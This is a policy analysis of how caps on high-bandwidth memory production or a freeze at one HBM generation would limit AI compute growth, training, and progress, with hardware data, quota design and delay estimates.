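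### Arithmetic speed and bandwidth over time

Engineers have worried about slow memory since at least 1990, and in 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the "memory wall". Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server chips tripled every two years, for a total increase of about 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years, or about 100-fold in total. They also timed language models on an Intel processor, running one input at a time. GPT-2, which writes token by token, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, although the models are about the same size and do a similar number of calculations.

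Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. However, their comparison uses 64-bit calculations, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models.

Nvidia's specifications for shorter numbers show a smaller and less regular gap between growth in arithmetic speed and growth in bandwidth. From the H100 to the B300, FP8 speed rose 2.5-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. From the B300 to Rubin, FP8 speed rose 3.5-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold, but dense 4-bit speed rose only 2.3-fold, from 15 to 35 petaFLOPS, so bandwidth kept up with it. The older trend is therefore a poor guide to how short of bandwidth each new chip will be.

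Nvidia has been able to match faster logic with more and faster HBM, but this has been expensive. Ma and Patterson find that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose as fast as its price per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4 bandwidth fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. A generation freeze would mostly prevent Nvidia from keeping up with faster logic this way.

### Generating text for reinforcement learning

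Training now includes a lot of decoding, because in reinforcement learning the model writes several answers to a problem. A program or another model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Only the adjustment resembles pre-training. According to *EfficientRollout* (2026), writing the answers takes nearly 70 per cent of the time in an average training step, and *NgramRL* (2026) reports that it can take more than 70 per cent.

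Developers can use larger batches for these answers than they could for a chatbot, because no user is waiting to read them. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes about 8,000 answers per step as typical for a model with 32 billion weights, with the answers divided among many chips. How far memory limits this work depends on whether the batches are large enough to keep the logic busy.

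In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of answers collected per step on fixed hardware at the Chinese company Tencent. With one of Tencent's own models, collecting four times as many answers took only 1.74 times as long (68 seconds instead of 39). With an open model from Alibaba, it took 2.93 times as long. By contrast, doubling the batch roughly doubled the time needed to adjust the weights, from 101 to 209 seconds.

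If arithmetic had limited how fast the chips wrote answers, four times as many answers should have taken about four times as long. The results are consistent with the chips spending much of their time reading weights, with each read serving more answers in the larger batches. But Li and colleagues measured time, not memory traffic, so other fixed delays could explain part of the saving.

Batch size also has limits. In the experiments with Alibaba's model, training reached its target score fastest with 1,024 problems per step, in 8.4 hours. With 2,048 problems, the model needed 60 per cent more answers to reach the same score, and the run took 14.7 hours. Memory capacity also limits the batch because, as *NgramRL* notes, the KV cache competes for memory with the weights and the other data that training needs. *EfficientRollout* finds that the batch shrinks as short answers finish, until a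 few long ones delay the whole step and leave most of the logic idle.

*WAR* (2026), however, tested a technique that uses spare arithmetic capacity to guess several tokens ahead and check them together. The technique greatly increased output with small batches but reduced it with large ones, and *WAR* attributes the reduction to the chip already being busy with ordinary decoding. Memory therefore probably limits some of the text generation in reinforcement learning, especially long answers and the end of each step, but less severely than it limits chatbots.

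### Which uses a memory limit would slow most

Slower or scarcer memory on each chip would hurt long conversations most, along with reasoning models and software agents that write thousands of tokens before they finish a task. NVIDIA, which benefits from high demand, claims that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. Pre-training would be affected least, along with tasks in which a model reads a lot and writes little, such as sorting documents. Ma and Patterson find that image generation with diffusion models increases demand for arithmetic but not for memory, so it would also lose little.

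Total bandwidth is therefore a reasonable guide to how much AI the world can run. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total is growing about fourfold a year. The estimate includes some chips that are not yet installed or never will be.

If training consisted only of pre-training, a memory limit would slow the use of finished models but largely spare frontier training. That would be a serious flaw for campaigners who mainly fear the training of more capable models. A chip with Rubin's logic and the B300's bandwidth would have a critical intensity of about 2,200 calculations per byte, well below the 5,500 of the large multiplication described earlier. It could therefore pre-train at close to Rubin's speed, but in the decoding example it would run 80 steps a second instead of 192.

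The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning varies widely. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports using more compute after pre-training than was used to pre-train the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85 per cent of the compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning, but does not separate the two. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a released model, out of about 53,000 in total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 per cent as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights, though those models are far too small to settle the question for frontier models.

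Shares of compute also understate the time chips spend on reinforcement learning, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. For example, if reinforcement learning accounts for half of a model's training calculations and runs at 10 per cent of peak speed, while pre-training runs at 25 per cent, it takes up about 71 per cent of the chips' time. If generating text fills 70 per cent of that, it takes half of all training time. Denain and Wu assume ranges that include both speeds in their main text, though their appendix assumes only 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning.

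Halving the memory bandwidth would then lengthen training by up to about 50 per cent. The increase would be up to about 15 per cent if reinforcement learning accounted for only a tenth of the calculations, and about 1 per cent for a model like the Indic one. These are upper limits because they assume that bandwidth always limits the speed of text generation. Serving a finished model could take up to twice as long in all three cases. So a limit on bandwidth would slow frontier training noticeably if reinforcement learning makes up as large a share of the calculations as Cursor's figures suggest, but it would slow the use of models more.

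The research behind a model would slow down too. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic training data, and generating that data is mostly decoding.

These effects all assume chips with less or slower memory. If designers kept the same amount of memory on each chip, a cap on memory volume would instead reduce the number of chips, and pre-training would lose as much computing power as decoding would. Pre-training would lose less only to the extent that designers built more chips with less memory on each.

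Developers could also protect training by reassigning chips that serve paying customers. They would lose revenue, but a company might accept that for a while if it expected a better model to earn more later. So even a limit that slowed every kind of work equally could reduce the use of AI well before it delayed the largest training runs.

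## Setting a cap on the volume of memory produced

A volume cap needs a level, a unit, a base year, and a way to divide the total among producers. The unit needs particular care because memory makers and their customers would expand whatever the rule did not count.

### Stacks, gigabytes, bandwidth, wafers or revenue

Stacks are the simplest unit to count, since each is a separate finished product. But a stack may contain 8, 12 or 16 memory dies. With 3 GB dies like those in the B300's memory, it would hold 24, 36 or 48 GB, so makers could double the memory they sold without selling more stacks. Taller stacks would fail more often during assembly, but failed stacks would not count toward the cap.

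A cap in gigabytes avoids that problem but ignores how much computing each gigabyte supports. One billion gigabytes a year would equip about 3.5 million B300s or 7.1 million H200s. Multiplying the number of chips by Nvidia's specifications gives the total speed of each fleet:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips per billion GB | Total arithmetic speed at FP8 (million petaFLOPS) | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
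|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 7.1 million | 14.2 | 34.0 |
| B200 | about 188 GB | 5.3 million | 26.6 | 42.6 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3.5 million | 17.4 | 27.8 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 3.5 million | 60.8 | 66.7 |

In the table, we assume that each of the B200's eight stacks holds as much memory as each of the H200's six, and that Rubin has as much memory as the B300.

A fleet of B300s has half as many chips as a fleet of H200s with the same total memory, but 22 per cent more arithmetic speed. The B200 is as fast as the B300 at FP8 and uses less memory, so a designer who went back to it could build about 53 per cent more chips from the same memory, raising total arithmetic speed and bandwidth by the same percentage. Moving from the B300 to Rubin would multiply arithmetic speed by 3.5 and bandwidth by 2.4 without using more memory. Governments could therefore hold the number of gigabytes constant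 for years while the compute built from them kept growing.

A cap on total bandwidth would be harder to get around. Each stack would count by how many bytes it can move per second, so an HBM4 stack would use 1.6 times as much of the cap as the fastest HBM3E stack. Arithmetic speed could still grow, but by less. From the H200 to Rubin, it rises 4.3-fold per gigabyte of memory but only 2.2-fold per unit of bandwidth.

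Manufacturers would respond to a bandwidth cap by adding gigabytes, which would not count toward the cap and would help operators run longer conversations and larger batches. They might also certify a stack at a low speed and let the customer run it faster. Published figures for Rubin's bandwidth already differ by about 15 per cent. Regulators would therefore have to test the highest speed at which each type of stack works reliably.

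Bandwidth is also difficult to measure from public data. Epoch AI multiplies quarterly chip shipments by the bandwidth of each chip, but Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, and the H200 has 76 per cent more memory. Epoch modelled the switch from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and gave more weight to curves that fitted six reported facts, such as total H200 production of about two million. Its estimate of total bandwidth ranged from 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, depending on which versions of each chip it assumed customers had bought. Governments wouldn't need such estimates for new production, because the makers know what they ship, but would need something similar to check claims about stacks sold years earlier.

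A cap on wafer starts would limit how many DRAM wafers makers could start as HBM, and would fix in advance how much of each fab remained for ordinary memory. Makers would respond by getting more usable memory from each wafer. In the earlier illustration of sixteen-die stacks, raising each die's chance of survival from 97 to 99 per cent would yield 39 per cent more finished memory from the same wafers. Each new DRAM process would add to that gain by making dies denser.

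Revenue is the worst of the five units, though it is the one outsiders know best and Epoch AI uses it to measure HBM supply. It depends on price as well as quantity. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, so a constant limit on revenue would have cut the gigabytes sold by about 26 per cent over those two years without any decision by a regulator. Makers could also get around the limit by charging less for HBM and more for the ordinary DRAM they sell to the same customer, or by letting customers pay for production lines, as some have reportedly offered to do at SK Hynix.

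A cap that counts both gigabytes and bandwidth would close the largest gaps. For example, governments could count a 36 GB stack of the fastest HBM3E as one unit and rate every other stack by its capacity or bandwidth relative to that one, whichever ratio is larger. A 48 GB stack of HBM3E would then count as 1.33 units and a 36 GB stack of HBM4 as 1.63. Designers could still add faster logic dies, so this rule, too, would only partly limit pre-training.

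### The base year

Governments would probably express the cap as a percentage of output in some past year, and the choice of year could matter as much as the percentage. The HBM market nearly doubled in value from 2024 to 2025, so if prices had been constant, a cap of 100 per cent of 2024 output would have cut 2025 output by almost half.

The last quarter of 2024 would be an especially poor baseline. Epoch AI could not attribute about 38 per cent of that quarter's HBM supply to the four largest chip designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before US export controls took effect. Counting that quarter would reward Samsung for a one-off rush of sales to China. Estimates for whole years are more reliable but still inexact. In about 5 per cent of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. Governments would do better to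 use the makers' audited production records.

The rush of late 2024 also shows how buyers would react to advance notice of a cap. If governments announced that next year's output would set each maker's quota, makers would have a reason to produce as much as they could, and their customers would have a reason to buy and store it. Basing quotas on a year that ended before negotiations began would remove the makers' incentive. To deal with stockpiling, governments would have to enforce the cap soon after announcing it, or subtract any unusual rise in inventories from the first year's quota.

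### Dividing the total among producers

A cap is easiest to divide among makers by their past output, but each would favour a different base period. SK Hynix would benefit from using 2025, when it was the largest supplier. Samsung would benefit from a period that included 2024, when it sold heavily to China, or a later one, after its newly approved HBM4 had reached full production. Governments could avoid this dispute by auctioning the quota, and would then collect much of the extra profit from scarcity that would otherwise go to the makers.

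A treaty that divided the cap among countries, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for AI chips, would have to state whether a company's output counts against its home country or the country where it operates. The choice matters for Micron, which makes much of its DRAM abroad. Setting China's quota would be harder. China produced little HBM in any past year, so a quota based on past output would leave CXMT with almost nothing and give China little reason to agree. A quota based on planned capacity would be easier for China to accept, but it would let Chinese output grow while everyone else's stood still. If the total were fixed, the other three makers would have to cut their output by as much as China's grew.

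Letting makers trade their quotas would make the supply of usable memory easier to predict. Suppose the cap is 100 million stacks and Samsung holds 30 million of them, but Nvidia rejects half of Samsung's stacks. With fixed quotas, customers receive 85 million usable stacks. If Samsung can sell the unused part of its quota to SK Hynix, customers receive all 100 million. Fixed quotas reduce AI chip output below what the cap allows, by an amount that depends on engineering setbacks and customers' tests. A government that wants 85 million stacks could set the cap at 85 million and allow trading. It might also limit the share that one company can hold, so that SK Hynix couldn't buy most of the quota and leave its rivals without the practice they need to make later generations of memory.

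Trading quota between years is riskier. A stack made this year still works next year, so a maker that borrowed from its future quota would put the same memory into service earlier and shorten the delay. Letting makers save unused quota would lengthen the delay at first, but they could build up a reserve and release it all at once. A limit on savings, such as 10 per cent of one year's quota, would keep some flexibility without allowing a large reserve.

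### Contracts that makers have already signed

A cap would conflict with the makers' long-term contracts, which cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 and 60 to 70 per cent of Samsung's. Both figures may include ordinary DRAM. If the same shares apply to HBM, a cap that exempted signed contracts could cut SK Hynix's output by less than half and Samsung's by at most 30 to 40 per cent.

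An exemption would also favour the customers who signed earliest, especially Nvidia, and leave smaller designers to share whatever remained. A proportional rule would be fairer to them. If the cap cut a maker's output by 30 per cent, each of its customers would receive 30 per cent less than it had ordered, and the law would protect the maker from claims over the undelivered memory. Customers who had paid for that memory in advance would need refunds. If governments preferred to exempt contracts, they would have to exempt only those signed before talks on a cap became public, or companies would hurry to sign more.

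A cap could also push the market price above the range agreed in SK Hynix's contracts. Contract holders would then pay less than the market price for memory, and some could resell it at a profit unless the contracts or the cap prohibited resale.

### How fast the stock of compute would still grow

A cap limits how much compute is added each year but leaves installed compute in place, so the total keeps growing for as long as makers produce more than wears out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes a similar point about spending, which could stay flat and still increase the total for years.

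Epoch AI finds that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 is growing 4.1-fold a year. If that stock is 1 today, it was about 0.24 a year ago, so the latest year's flow accounts for about 76 per cent of it. More generally, if the stock has been growing *g*-fold a year and governments hold the flow at a fraction *a* of the latest year's, then after *n* years:

stock = 1 + n × a × (1 − 1/g)

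The following table applies this formula to two caps and compares them with paths on which the flow can grow.

| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow held at half the latest year's | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Flow held at the latest year's | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Stock doubles each year | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| No cap, flow doubles each year | 2.5 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| No cap, flow grows 2.5-fold each year | 2.9 | 7.6 | 19.4 |

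A cautious guess is that annual memory production would double each year without a cap. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If total bandwidth kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach 69 times its present level after three years, though shortages of power or money would probably prevent that.

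The third row matches the growth limit in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one doubling of compute a year. Reaching that limit would require memory production to rise by about a third in the first year and then double annually. Holding production constant would therefore be much stricter than Plan A after the first year.

If memory production were held constant, the stock would take three years to reach the level that an uncapped industry with doubling production would reach in about 15 months, a delay of 21 months. Halving production would extend the delay by only six months, to 27, so most of the delay over three years comes from stopping the growth in production. The difference between the two caps grows if they last longer. Reaching 11.6 times today's stock would take 14 years at constant production and 28 years at half that rate, if no chips ever wore out.

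### The assumptions behind the calculation

The choice of measure changes these results little. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the stock roughly tripled in 2025. With those growth rates, a constant flow would bring the stock to 3.1 or 3.0 times its present size after three years, compared with 3.3 times for bandwidth. The measure matters more for the uncapped trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of findings updated in November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents, which takes account of memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic speed for 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold.

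The calculation also assumes that the cap holds constant the total bandwidth of the memory produced each year. If governments capped gigabytes instead, and bandwidth per gigabyte rose from the B300's level in the latest year's chips to Rubin's level in every new chip, the bandwidth added each year would be 2.4 times larger. After three years, the stock of bandwidth would be 6.4 times its present size, almost twice what it would be under a bandwidth cap.

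Retirements would slow the growth of the stock. Epoch AI gives a likely lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia's AI chips. With the stock growing 4.1-fold a year, less than 2 per cent of today's bandwidth is in chips more than three years old, so with a six-year lifespan almost nothing would retire before the fourth year of a cap. With a three-year lifespan, all of today's chips would be gone after three years, and constant production would leave a stock 2.3 times today's, instead of 3.3 times without retirements.

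Over a longer period, the stock would stop growing as old chips were retired. At a constant flow, it settles at the yearly flow multiplied by a chip's lifespan. That would limit the stock to 2.3 times today's level if chips last three years, or 4.5 times if they last six. Halving the flow would halve those limits. Owners would probably keep chips longer if they couldn't buy enough new ones, so the higher figures are more likely.

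Finally, a cap would take months to affect the compute in use. Stacks leave the memory maker at least eight weeks before the finished chip ships, and data centres then have to install the chip. Customers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. With a one-quarter delay, nearly five months would pass before a cut in memory production affected running compute. If bandwidth kept growing 4.1-fold a year meanwhile, the running stock would rise by about 80 per cent before the cap began to slow it. Stockpiled stacks would delay the effect further.

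Some companies' compute can also grow faster than the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. If it rose from 20 to 40 per cent during three years of constant flow, their compute would grow 6.5-fold while the world's grew 3.3-fold. A cap on memory would not fully constrain the largest developers until they had little room left to increase their share.

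### How much delay in AI progress this buys

Governments would want a cap in order to slow AI progress, but the connection between compute and progress is uncertain. The AI Futures Project has built a model that estimates it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes forecasts for several milestones, including superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An earlier milestone is the automated coder, which the project defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI.

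In early 2026 one of the model's developers used an unreleased version of it, with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, to test what would happen if compute stopped growing. The developer posted the results in an online discussion of a proposed American moratorium on data centres. Without a limit, the automated coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. When the compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrived in 2039 and superintelligence took well over five more years. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, about a year later than without a limit, and superintelligence followed four years after that.

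The developer explained the nine-year delay with a simplified version of the model. Better AI comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software, which researchers improve by running experiments. Interviews and surveys are the basis for the model's assumption that ten times more compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times more productive. A hundred times more researchers and programmers would raise productivity only about threefold. At recent growth rates, compute therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the yearly growth in research productivity, and people for the other 30 per cent.

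If compute stops growing, software progress slows gradually because researchers keep the chips they already have. It falls towards 30 per cent of its normal rate and averages about 50 per cent over the first 12 years. Training runs also stop getting larger. If larger runs would have contributed about half of all progress and software the other half, overall progress averages about a quarter of its normal rate, so three years of progress would take twelve. A limit that starts in 2029 achieves much less because by then developers have two more years of chips and software and only about 1.2 years of work left.

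This test held the stock of compute flat, which amounts to a ban on all new AI chips except replacements for old ones. A cap on memory production would let the stock keep growing. The model's rule for experiments gives a rough idea of the difference, assuming compute for experiments grows in line with the world's stock. Over three years, research productivity would rise 1.6-fold if the flow of new compute stayed constant, 1.35-fold if it were held at half that level, and 2.65-fold if it doubled every year. With a flat stock, compute would contribute no increase. The delay from a constant flow would therefore be well short of nine years, even if the cap began in 2027, but this rule alone isn't enough to convert productivity into a date.

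The dates are unstable. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. By the project's next quarterly update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, even a cap starting in January 2027 would have only about 18 months to work, and would affect running compute for about 13 of them. The comparison between the two test runs is more useful than either date because it shows how quickly the benefit of a limit shrinks as developers accumulate chips.

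Critics of compute limits object that software will keep improving on whatever chips exist, until developers can train on one machine what now takes a data centre. A participant in the same discussion thought that the chips already in place were enough for AI that is superhuman in most respects, and that ending all processor production worldwide would multiply the time left by only 1.3 to 3. Developers can also improve the software around a finished model, such as the tools that let it write files and check its own work, with far less compute than they need to train a new one. Epoch AI expects efficiency to improve fast enough that small, cheap models will soon match today's best, even if compute becomes scarce.

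Efficient methods, however, usually take much less compute to run than to discover. Researchers usually find out which ideas work by testing them at increasing scale, and many ideas that help small models don't help large ones. A method that would eventually run in one data centre might take many data centres' worth of failed experiments to find. The AI Futures Model includes this effect, so software progress slows in its results when compute stops growing. Efficiency gains weaken a cap most for abilities that developers have already reached, because developers can reduce the compute these need without exploring anything new. A cap would therefore probably delay new abilities more than it would stop existing ones from spreading.

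Software progress makes a fixed cap less strict over time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, developers can do twice as much each year with the same compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues face the same problem with their limit on training runs, and propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel could lower it whenever tests showed a model matching earlier performance with less compute. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without full approval by the Parliament. A memory cap could be revised in the same way, but lowering it would take months to affect the amount of compute in use, and even under a cap of zero, the existing stock would shrink only as hardware was retired.

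### Lifting the cap

When governments lifted the cap, makers could move wafer capacity from ordinary DRAM back to HBM. At a trade ratio of three to one, cutting HBM output by 500 million gigabytes would free enough capacity to make 1.5 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and that capacity could later be used to make the 500 million gigabytes of HBM again. Makers would also need the extra machines that HBM requires, so how fast they could switch back would depend on whether they had kept them.

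If a cap halved production, makers that expected it to be temporary might keep the unused machines in working order. They could then restart them within months after the cap ended, though new wafers would still have to go through the whole process and Nvidia might want to test the stacks again. If a cap only held production constant, makers would have no idle HBM machines and would have to buy more to increase output.

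In its current expansion, SK Hynix wants to install its new HBM4 machines two to eight months after the November 2026 talks with suppliers. With some time added to reach full output, a conversion might therefore take about a year, much less than building a new fab. It would take longer if all the makers ordered machines at once, since Hanmi supplies nearly all of SK Hynix's bonding machines.

Quickly converting DRAM fabs to HBM after a cap ended could undo much of the delay. Suppose governments hold HBM production constant for three years, while makers build DRAM fabs that can switch to HBM immediately. If chip output then jumped to where it would have been without a cap, the stock of chips would rise from 3.3 to 15.4 times today's level in the fourth year. Without the cap, it would have reached 23.7 times today's level. The uncapped stock would therefore go from 3.5 times as large as the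 capped stock when the cap ended to 1.5 times as large a year later.

Such a jump would need logic dies and packaging as well as memory, and TSMC would have had little reason to expand either for chips without memory. If AI chip output could only double in the first year after the cap, as CoWoS capacity nearly did in 2025, the stock would reach about 4.8 times today's level instead of 15.4. Governments could keep growth near that lower figure by raising the cap in yearly steps, which would also give buyers of ordinary DRAM time to prepare for losing the extra supply.

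## Freezing memory at one generation

A generation freeze has to specify which improvements it forbids, because HBM improves in several ways at once and a rule against one kind of improvement could leave the others unrestricted. Chip designers could also respond by putting more of the older memory on each chip.

### What changes between generations

A new generation can have more or denser memory dies, a wider interface or faster connections. The circuits in the base die determine how fast the connections can run and how much energy they use.

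The table's data on older generations comes from Ma and Patterson, and its data on the HBM4 standard comes from JEDEC, the industry association that writes memory standards. The rest comes from the producers' products, samples and plans.

| Generation | Year | Data connections | Gigabits per second per connection | TB/s per stack | Dies per stack | GB per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 0.46 | up to 12 | up to 24 |
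| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 0.82 | up to 12 | up to 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1.25 | up to 16 | up to 48 |
| HBM4, JEDEC standard | 2025 | 2,048 | 8 | 2.05 | 4 to 16 | up to 64 |
| HBM4, fastest sold | 2026 | 2,048 | about 11 | 2.8 | 12 | 36 |
| HBM4E, samples | 2027 | 2,048 | 14 to 16 | 3.6 to 4.1 | 12 | 48 |
| HBM5, planned | 2028 | not announced | 32 or more | not announced | not announced | not announced |

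HBM4 running at 11 gigabits per second per connection has 2.2 times the bandwidth of the fastest HBM3E, mostly because its interface has twice as many connections. Each connection is only 12 per cent faster. Capacity has not changed so far, with a 12-die stack holding 36 GB in both generations. HBM4E keeps the same number of connections but runs them faster, and its dies hold a third more data, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026).

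Micron's roadmap, reported in EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026), lists HBM5 for 2028, HBM5E for 2029 and HBM6 for 2030. If HBM5 kept 2,048 connections and reached TSMC's target speed, reported in Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026), a stack would deliver about 8.2 terabytes per second, more than six times as much as HBM3E.

TSMC is relevant because it now makes base dies. Memory makers produced the HBM3E base die with a DRAM process, but logic processes offer faster transistors that run at lower voltage. TSMC uses a 12-nanometre process for HBM4 base dies and plans a 3-nanometre one for HBM5. Samsung makes its own HBM4E base dies at 4 nanometres.

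### Obstacles to taller stacks

JEDEC's HBM4 standard allows stacks up to 775 micrometres tall, up from 720 for HBM3E. Jaesik Lee of SK Hynix told the Hot Chips chip-design conference in August 2026 that the limit comes from the thickness of a logic wafer, which is also 775 micrometres. The cooling plate rests on both the processor and the memory beside it, so a taller stack would stick up above the processor (Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026)).

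The dies in a taller stack therefore have to be thinner and closer together. Each die and the gap beneath it can take up at most about 65 micrometres in a 12-die stack and about 48 in a 16-die stack, less some room for the base die. Dies this thin warp easily. SK Hynix also has to fill gaps half as high as those in its 12-die stacks. Lee said the main difficulty of 16-die stacks is filling these gaps while keeping the dies flat.

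Heat also becomes harder to manage, because a stack of thinner dies contains proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat poorly, and faster connections release more heat in the same area. SK Hynix plans to put a block of heat-conducting material next to the hottest part of the base die. TrendForce (2026) reports that this could lower thermal resistance by more than 30 per cent. Samsung is developing a similar block. According to Lee, SK Hynix cannot add its blocks to generations already in design, so they will probably first appear in HBM5.

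Today's stacks have tiny solder bumps between the dies. Hybrid bonding replaces the bumps with direct copper-to-copper joints. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how a machine places the dies together at room temperature, then heats them above 200°C until the oxide and copper on one face bond to those on the other. Without bumps and filled gaps between the dies, a stack of the same height can hold more or thicker dies, heat escapes more easily, and the connections can be less than 18 micrometres apart.

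The bonds are hard to make reliably. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) explains that tiny voids between the surfaces raise electrical resistance and can cause failures as the stack heats and cools. Bonding whole wafers gives good alignment, but a bad die on any wafer can ruin its stack. If 95 per cent of the dies on each wafer were good, only 44 per cent of 16-die stacks would be free of bad dies. Makers can avoid this by testing the dies and bonding only the good ones, but they then have to align each die separately.

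### The producers' progress by late 2026

SK Hynix was mass-producing 12-die HBM4 by August 2026, and customers were testing its 16-die version, which holds 48 GB. It had shipped samples of 12-die HBM4E in June (Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026)). The company has verified a 12-die stack made with hybrid bonding, but Wccftech notes that the company did not disclose the yield. Lee expects hybrid bonding to arrive with HBM5 at the earliest.

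Samsung's 12-die HBM4E passed Nvidia's tests in late September, according to *Samsung сможет заработать ещё больше денег. Чипы HBM4E прошли квалификацию Nvidia* (2026). Samsung plans to begin mass production in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half, CNews reports. Micron is making HBM4 in high volume at 2.8 terabytes per second per stack, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’*. It has scheduled HBM4E for 2027.

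Customers seem willing to wait for taller stacks. *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade* (Zafar, 2026) summarises Korean reports that Nvidia and other large buyers had postponed their demand for taller stacks, that talks about 16-die products were inactive, and that HBM4E might stay at 12 dies. JEDEC was also considering a height limit of 825 to 900 micrometres, which would let makers use solder bumps for longer. A ban on stacks of more than 12 dies would therefore change little before HBM5.

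### Matching eight new stacks with eighteen old ones

An AI chip with eight stacks of the fastest HBM3E has about 10 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A chip with eight stacks of HBM4 running at 11 gigabits per second per connection has 22.5 terabytes per second. A designer limited to HBM3E could match the HBM4 chip with 18 stacks, or 19 if each stack delivered 1.2 terabytes per second instead of 1.25. Sixteen stacks would be enough to match the 19.2 terabytes per second that NVIDIA currently lists for Rubin.

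Fitting that many stacks around the processor is difficult. The largest die that standard lithography machines can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, so two placed end to end measure 26 by 66 millimetres. Older HBM stacks measure about 10 by 11 millimetres, according to ServeTheHome, so six would fit along each long side and two along each short side. Those 16 stacks would leave no edge free for connections to other chips.

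Designers could make room for more stacks by using several smaller logic dies, which have more total edge than two large ones of the same area. They could also place memory farther from the processor, as JEDEC's new SPHBM4 standard allows. SPHBM4 combines HBM4's memory dies with a different base die, which sends the same data over 512 faster connections instead of 2,048. The stacks can then sit on an ordinary organic substrate, and JEDEC says this could increase the number of stacks per package. Older memory dies would need a new base die to work this way.

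Eighteen stacks would also use more of inputs that are already scarce. At 36 GB each, they would hold 648 GB, more than twice Rubin's 288 GB. Together with two of the largest logic dies, they would cover about 3,700 square millimetres, compared with 2,840 for the same dies with eight HBM4 stacks. Each CoWoS wafer would therefore yield roughly a quarter fewer packages.

Shorter stacks would solve the memory problem. According to ServeTheHome, each group of four dies in a stack serves the entire interface, so extra groups add capacity but no bandwidth. If makers sold four-die HBM3E stacks of 12 GB, 18 of them would hold only 216 GB. Packaging would then be the main constraint, and TSMC's packages are getting larger.

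A freeze on each stack would also need a limit on the package's total bandwidth, such as 10 terabytes per second. This would be better than limiting the number of stacks, because a limit on number would encourage designers to use the fastest stacks available. Operators could still spread a model over twice as many chips to get the same bandwidth, but they would need more logic dies and lose time sending messages between packages.

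### Legal definitions of a frozen generation

The simplest law would forbid any memory newer than a named standard, such as HBM3E, but one standard can cover a wide range of speeds. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, says HBM3E typically runs at 9.2 to 9.8 gigabits per second, and advanced versions at up to 12.4. At 12.4, a stack would move about 1.6 terabytes per second, almost as much as an HBM4 stack at its lowest speed of 6.4 gigabits per second. Nvidia's B300 gets only 1 terabyte per second from each of its HBM3E stacks, so designers could raise bandwidth considerably without moving to a newer generation.

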